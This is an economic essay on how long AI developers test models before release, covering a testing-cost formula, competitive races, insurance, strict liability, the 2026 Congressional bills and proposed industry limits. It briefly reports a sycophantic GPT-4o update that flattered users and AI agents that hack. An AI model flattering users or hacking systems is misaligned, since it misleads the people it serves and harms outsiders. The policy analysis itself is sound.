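An invented product has 100 faults, each with a discovery rate of 0.1 a week. A fix costs $1 million before release and $5 million after, and each week of delay costs $10 million. Testers initially find ten faults a week, which saves $40 million a week. The ratio inside the logarithm is 40/10 = 4, so T* is 10 × ln 4, or 13.9 weeks. By then 25 faults are left. The total cost is $339 million, compared with $500 million for an immediate release.

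Now suppose competition raises the cost of delay to $40 million a week, while the product and the testers stay the same. The ratio falls to 1, so its logarithm is zero and the developer should release at once, with all 100 faults.

So far the model includes only the developer's own costs. If each fault left in the product also does $15 million of harm to outsiders, the release time with the lowest total cost is 10 × ln(10 × 19 ÷ 40), or 15.6 weeks. Waiting that long instead of releasing at once would save other people about $1.2 billion but cost the developer an extra $307 million, so a developer that considers only its own costs will not do it.

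Users can also lose from delay. If they lose $60 million of benefits for each week without the product, the full cost of delay is $100 million a week and the best release time for everyone drops to 6.4 weeks. At $150 million a week, immediate release is best for everyone, even with the harm to outsiders. External costs are an argument for longer testing only where they outweigh external benefits.

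Developers don't know *a* in advance, but they can still decide when to stop testing. They can multiply the number of faults they found last week by what finding each one saved, and stop when the result is less than the cost of another week's delay. However, the count also falls to zero when the tests can't detect the remaining faults, so this rule can end testing too early. None of OpenAI's tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update measured sycophancy, so the update would easily have passed under this rule.

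### Cheap patches

Once a software company has written a patch, each extra copy costs it almost nothing, so the more customers it has, the less the patch costs per sale. *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models how this gives a company that expects more customers a reason to release a buggier product earlier and fix it afterwards.

According to the abstract of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software monopolist in the paper's model releases its product later and with fewer bugs than would be best for society. A plausible reason is that customers gain more from early use than the monopolist can charge them, so it undervalues speed. When Arora and colleagues added a competitor to the model, the company with the more valuable product launched earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, but made up for it by patching more.

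This is probably the best theoretical defence of early release, but it depends on whom the bugs hurt. Customers can refuse to pay full price for a buggy product, which gives its maker some reason to fix it, but a bystander whose data leaks has no such influence.

Patches also help only if people install them. August, Dao and Kim cite data from 2014 in which fewer than 29% of Windows systems were up to date. Microsoft patched a critical Windows flaw in March 2017, and two months later the WannaCry ransomware still hit more than 200,000 unpatched computers. Developers that host their own AI models avoid this problem.

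However, hosting does not necessarily make companies more patient. *Patching the Cloud* compares companies that run software for their customers with companies whose customers run it themselves. The hosting company bears a larger share of the cost of defects, yet in the model its best strategy is to release earlier, with more defects, and fix a smaller proportion of them. It also makes a larger profit.

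The formula shows one way this could happen. Suppose hosting doubles the extra cost of a missed fault from $4 million to $8 million but also triples the cost of delay from $10 million to $30 million, because each week on the market earns more. The cheapest release time then falls from 13.9 weeks to 9.8. Making a developer pay for more of its faults lengthens testing only if the cost of delay rises more slowly.

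### Learning from users and harm that lasts

OpenAI defends iterative deployment by arguing that use reveals faults that tests miss. If testers could never find more than 60 of the 100 faults in the original example, the cheapest release time would fall from 13.9 weeks to 8.8, since waiting longer would do little about the other 40.

But a developer can learn from use without releasing the product to everyone. A trial with volunteers or a small share of customers may find faults faster while limiting the damage from each. If such a trial doubled the discovery rate to 0.2, the developer in the original example would finish in 10.4 weeks and leave half as many faults as before. At the higher delay cost of $40 million a week, the developer would test for 3.5 weeks instead of not at all. Faster testing is therefore one of the few changes that can lead a developer to check more voluntarily.

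The formula is least reliable for rare disasters. Suppose each fault left in the product has one chance in 1,000 of causing $20 billion of damage. That adds $20 million to the expected cost of each fault. But a developer worth $2 billion can't lose more than it has, so it counts only $2 million of this. With a delay cost of $40 million a week and no other harm to outsiders, the developer would wait 4.1 weeks, while the best wait for everyone would be 17.9 weeks. Lawyers call such a developer judgment-proof because no court could collect the remaining $18 billion.

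Money may not repair such damage anyway. A developer that waits can still cancel the launch if it learns something alarming, but it cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them. The formula leaves out the value of being able to cancel, so it understates the case for waiting when harm is irreversible.

### Races between rivals

In a race, the cost of delay depends on what competitors do. Suppose $10 million of the $40 million weekly cost is the developer's own, and the other $30 million is business that moves to whichever company launches first. Two identical developers can each release immediately or test for 13.9 weeks, the testing time that would cost least if the rival's timing did not matter. A 13.9-week lead is worth about $416 million to the company that has it and costs the other the same amount. The table gives one developer's total cost.

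| | Rival tests for 13.9 weeks | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests for 13.9 weeks | $339 million | $755 million |
| Developer releases at once | $84 million | $500 million |

Releasing at once is cheaper for each company, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release at once and pay $500 million each, although each would have paid only $339 million if both had waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation that *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* describes.

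The race also widens the gap between private and public interests. Sales that move from one developer to another are not a loss to society, so, leaving aside what users lose by waiting, delay costs society only $10 million a week. With $15 million of outside harm per fault, the best wait for society is 29.4 weeks, not 15.6.

All of this depends on the lead being worth $30 million a week. Golder and Tellis found that almost half of the companies that were first in their markets failed, so a developer may well overestimate what it gains by being first. A developer that believes the lead is valuable will rush even if it's wrong, and its rivals will have to decide how to respond.

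### The case that safety pays

Waiting pays the developer only when ab(c₂ − c₁) is greater than c₃, that is, when the first week of testing saves the developer more than a week's delay costs. "Safety pays" is a good argument for developers who meet this condition. However sincerely the others care about their reputations, it won't persuade them unless they are willing to lose money.

Waiting has to save a leading AI company a lot of money to be worthwhile. If a general release of Claude Mythos Preview would have added 10% to Anthropic's revenue, the invented figure used earlier, each week of delay cost about $58 million in sales. Few known fines or repair bills come near that. But a week of testing could be worth as much if it cut the chance of a $5.8 billion loss by one percentage point. Meta's settlement of up to $18 billion over harm to children makes losses of that size believable. The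 largest companies' financial reason to wait is therefore mostly to avoid rare and very expensive failures, which are also the hardest to estimate.

Customers provide the strongest support for the idea that waiting can pay the developer. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which about 60% of business leaders said they had intentionally slowed their use of AI over concerns about errors and malfunctions. A developer that could prove its product was reliable might win some of these customers. Testing would then earn money as well as prevent losses, which would lower the net cost of delay.

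Insurance could strengthen the effect, because insurers could charge higher premiums to developers that rush, before anything went wrong. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use a product's performance test scores when setting prices, and ask whether auditors have checked the product against a recognised standard. There is a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to manage the new hazard of electricity.

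Some evidence also suggests that developers will accept delay. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes the company's leaders as saying the pause came "at a real competitive cost". But it followed the Hugging Face intrusion and began while California was investigating the company, so OpenAI may simply have raised its estimate of what another failure would cost. The company also paused development rather than postponing a deployment.

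### The case that it does not

Most customers can't see how long a developer tested a model, so one rushed launch may do little harm to the developer's reputation. The 60% of business leaders who slowed their adoption of AI did so because of AI's errors in general. If a careless developer scares these customers away from AI, careful developers lose sales too, so the careless one bears only part of the damage.

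Insurance does not yet supply the missing incentive either. Trout and colleagues report that most of the risk from AI agents falls under "silent coverage", meaning older policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Silent coverage makes rushed deployment cheaper because the insurer pays for some of the faults without raising the premium.

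Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. An exclusion gives a solvent company more reason to be careful, since it must now pay for its own failures, but it also leaves victims with less to collect from a company that cannot pay damages. The largest losses are also hard to insure. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once. For such catastrophes, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by the frontier developers, or a government backstop. A mutual would give each developer a financial reason to watch the others, while a backstop could weaken developers' incentive to be careful if taxpayers ended up paying for the failures of rushed deployments.

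Developers also have less reason to wait because a launch brings in revenue this quarter, whereas a lawsuit may take years to reach a verdict, and the managers who chose the launch date may have left by then. Because of this delay, and because other people bear some of the harm, self-interest alone is unlikely to produce enough testing across the industry.

The argument that safety pays is most convincing for an update to a product that business customers already depend on, where the developer loses little by waiting and faults are easy to trace. It is weakest for the first product in a new market, particularly if its faults spread harm across many people who are not customers.

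### Which terms the remedies would change

The proposals under discussion in autumn 2026 would change different parts of the formula. The table uses only invented figures. It starts from the developer that would release at once, which loses $40 million for each week of delay and causes $15 million of harm to outsiders per fault.

| Change | Effect on the formula | New release time |
|---|---|---|
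| Strict liability for all outside harm | c₂ rises from $5 million to $20 million | 15.6 weeks |
| Liability for hacking only, a fifth of the harm | c₂ rises to $8 million | 5.6 weeks |
| Insurance premium of $5 million per expected fault | c₂ rises to $10 million | 8.1 weeks |
| Agreement that ends the race for an early lead | c₃ falls to $10 million | 13.9 weeks |
| Tests that find faults twice as fast | b rises to 0.2 | 3.5 weeks |
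| Legal minimum of 20 business days | None; the law sets T | 4 weeks |

The legal minimum is the period that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most tests. In this example, it would still leave about 67 of the 100 faults. Its advantage is that a regulator can check a date more easily than estimate anyone's costs.

### Strict liability

Strict liability is the most direct remedy in the model because it adds the outside harm to c₂. The developer then chooses to test for 15.6 weeks, without a regulator having to know how long testing should take.

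Ordinary negligence law could in theory achieve the same. If a court would hold the developer liable for releasing before 15.6 weeks, waiting that long costs the developer $807 million, compared with $2 billion for releasing at once. But the court has to know how long the developer should have tested and find out how long it did. If the court considers five weeks reasonable, the developer will test for five weeks.

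Judges faced a similar problem with mass-produced goods. Lawfare, a legal news site, quotes Justice Roger Traynor's observation that manufacturing processes were "frequently valuable secrets" that the public could neither see nor understand. Courts responded by making manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. AI model testing is hidden in much the same way.

Some legal scholars would go further and have the law treat advanced AI like blasting with dynamite. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI development to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which already carry strict liability because they are uncommon and create large risks even when people take care. Porcaro's *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (2026), written after the Hugging Face intrusion, makes a similar case and argues that American law already provides a rule for who should pay.

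Strict liability has substantial drawbacks. Kahn warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets. Each concern makes sense in terms of the model. Strict liability can't make a judgment-proof company pay, and it doesn't help victims who never discover what harmed them. A developer that gives its AI away earns little from each use but could owe damages for all of them. And a developer that must pay for its customers' mistakes may prefer to run the service itself and keep the profit.

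Someone also has to decide how to divide liability. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) lists four parties that could be held responsible: the model's maker, the cloud provider, the company that customised and deployed the agent, and the user who gave it the task. If the law makes the maker liable for everything, the deployer has less reason to test the system in its own setting, where many faults first appear.

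Strict liability can also make a developer wait too long, because the developer must pay for harm to outsiders but isn't paid for benefits it can't capture. In the example where users lose $60 million for each week of delay, the best time to release is after 6.4 weeks, but a strictly liable developer would still wait 15.6. In a law-review article on AI models, Ramakrishnan considers these "externalized benefits" when comparing negligence with strict liability.

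*Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should...*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends that safety researchers who work on liability concentrate on turning good safety ideas into legal duties. A duty to run a particular test is narrower than strict liability, but the developer knows in advance what it has to do. The law can impose both. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, supports holding AI companies liable but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation.

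### The bills in Congress

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which concerns hacking by AI agents. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent cause damage recklessly.

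This differs from strict liability because a developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing. As in a negligence case, though, a cancelled security test could count against the developer. It would raise c₂ for only one kind of harm, and not for others such as false medical advice or a biased loan decision. Murphy also said that executives could go to prison. The formula doesn't cover that threat, because a prison sentence would fall on the executives personally and couldn't be passed on to shareholders as a fine can.

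At a Senate hearing the day before, the law professor Paul Ohm went further, proposing strict liability for serious injuries and deaths tied to AI-related cyber incidents and a right for consumers to sue over cyberattacks by agents (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). In the House, Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Easier lawsuits would raise c₂ by increasing the share of harm that developers pay for.

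*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Senator Hawley's office, presents an older proposal, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, as a way to encourage safe design "rather than rushing AI systems to market". The bill would classify AI systems as products, which would settle a question that OpenAI is disputing in court. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) objects that the bill would set back American AI.

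Many of Hawley's fellow Republicans share that worry. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quotes Joni Ernst of Iowa: "What we don’t want to do is fall behind China." In the model's terms, she is claiming that delay harms the country as well as the developer. That may be true, but it supports a shorter wait only if the lost weeks matter more than the faults that testing would have caught.

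The White House has relied on promises. On 29 September, executives from AI companies signed a commitment to safety controls and audits. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding". Such a promise changes none of the terms by itself, but it could raise c₂ if customers leave a company that breaks it, or if a state sues that company for deceiving the public.

Congress could also reward AI companies that accept outside audits and disclosure by giving them immunity from liability. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes proposals of this kind. Audits might raise *b* by finding faults sooner. But immunity would lower c₂, so a developer that had passed its audit would have less reason to keep testing. The exchange makes sense only if the audit is better than the checks that liability would have produced.

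### Agreements between developers

If both developers in the race had to wait, each would save $161 million. An agreement to wait could achieve this saving by removing the part of c₃ that comes from the other developer's early launch, and no court would have to put a price on harm.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested "common limits" on development that companies would not cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on 30 November for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up.

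These limits would apply to a model's capabilities, not to how long a developer tests it before release, so a company could stay within them and still rush a product out. The agreement would slow the race mainly at the frontier, where a week's lead is probably worth most.

Pachocki suggests measuring perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that companies divide text into tokens (words or pieces of words) differently, and that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 100. If the first company divides the passage into 130 tokens and the second into 160, the error per token is 0.77 for the first and 0.63 for the second. A common limit of 0.7 would stop only the second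 company.

On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan raised the further problem that perplexity measures a model before the later stages of training. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same perplexity, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's own capability index. If an agreement capped only the early stage, developers would put more effort into the later ones, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

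Any agreement also has to deter cheating. In the race example, a developer whose rival is waiting can cut its cost from $339 million to $84 million by releasing at once. A penalty would have to exceed $255 million to deter it, and somebody would have to notice the breach in time. OpenAI named no outside verifier in its proposals. Kaplan's reply mentioned evaluators embedded in the companies, who might be able to verify compliance if their contracts let them report what they saw.

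Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back products may be breaking it. AI companies have asked for an antitrust exemption, and Hawley has refused to support one. Suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement that gives everybody time to test could also protect the leading companies from cheaper competitors.

An agreement also cannot remove the pressure created by companies that don't sign it. If half of the $30 million a week would go to those companies, the cost of delay falls only to $25 million a week, and the developer in the example waits 4.7 weeks instead of 13.9.
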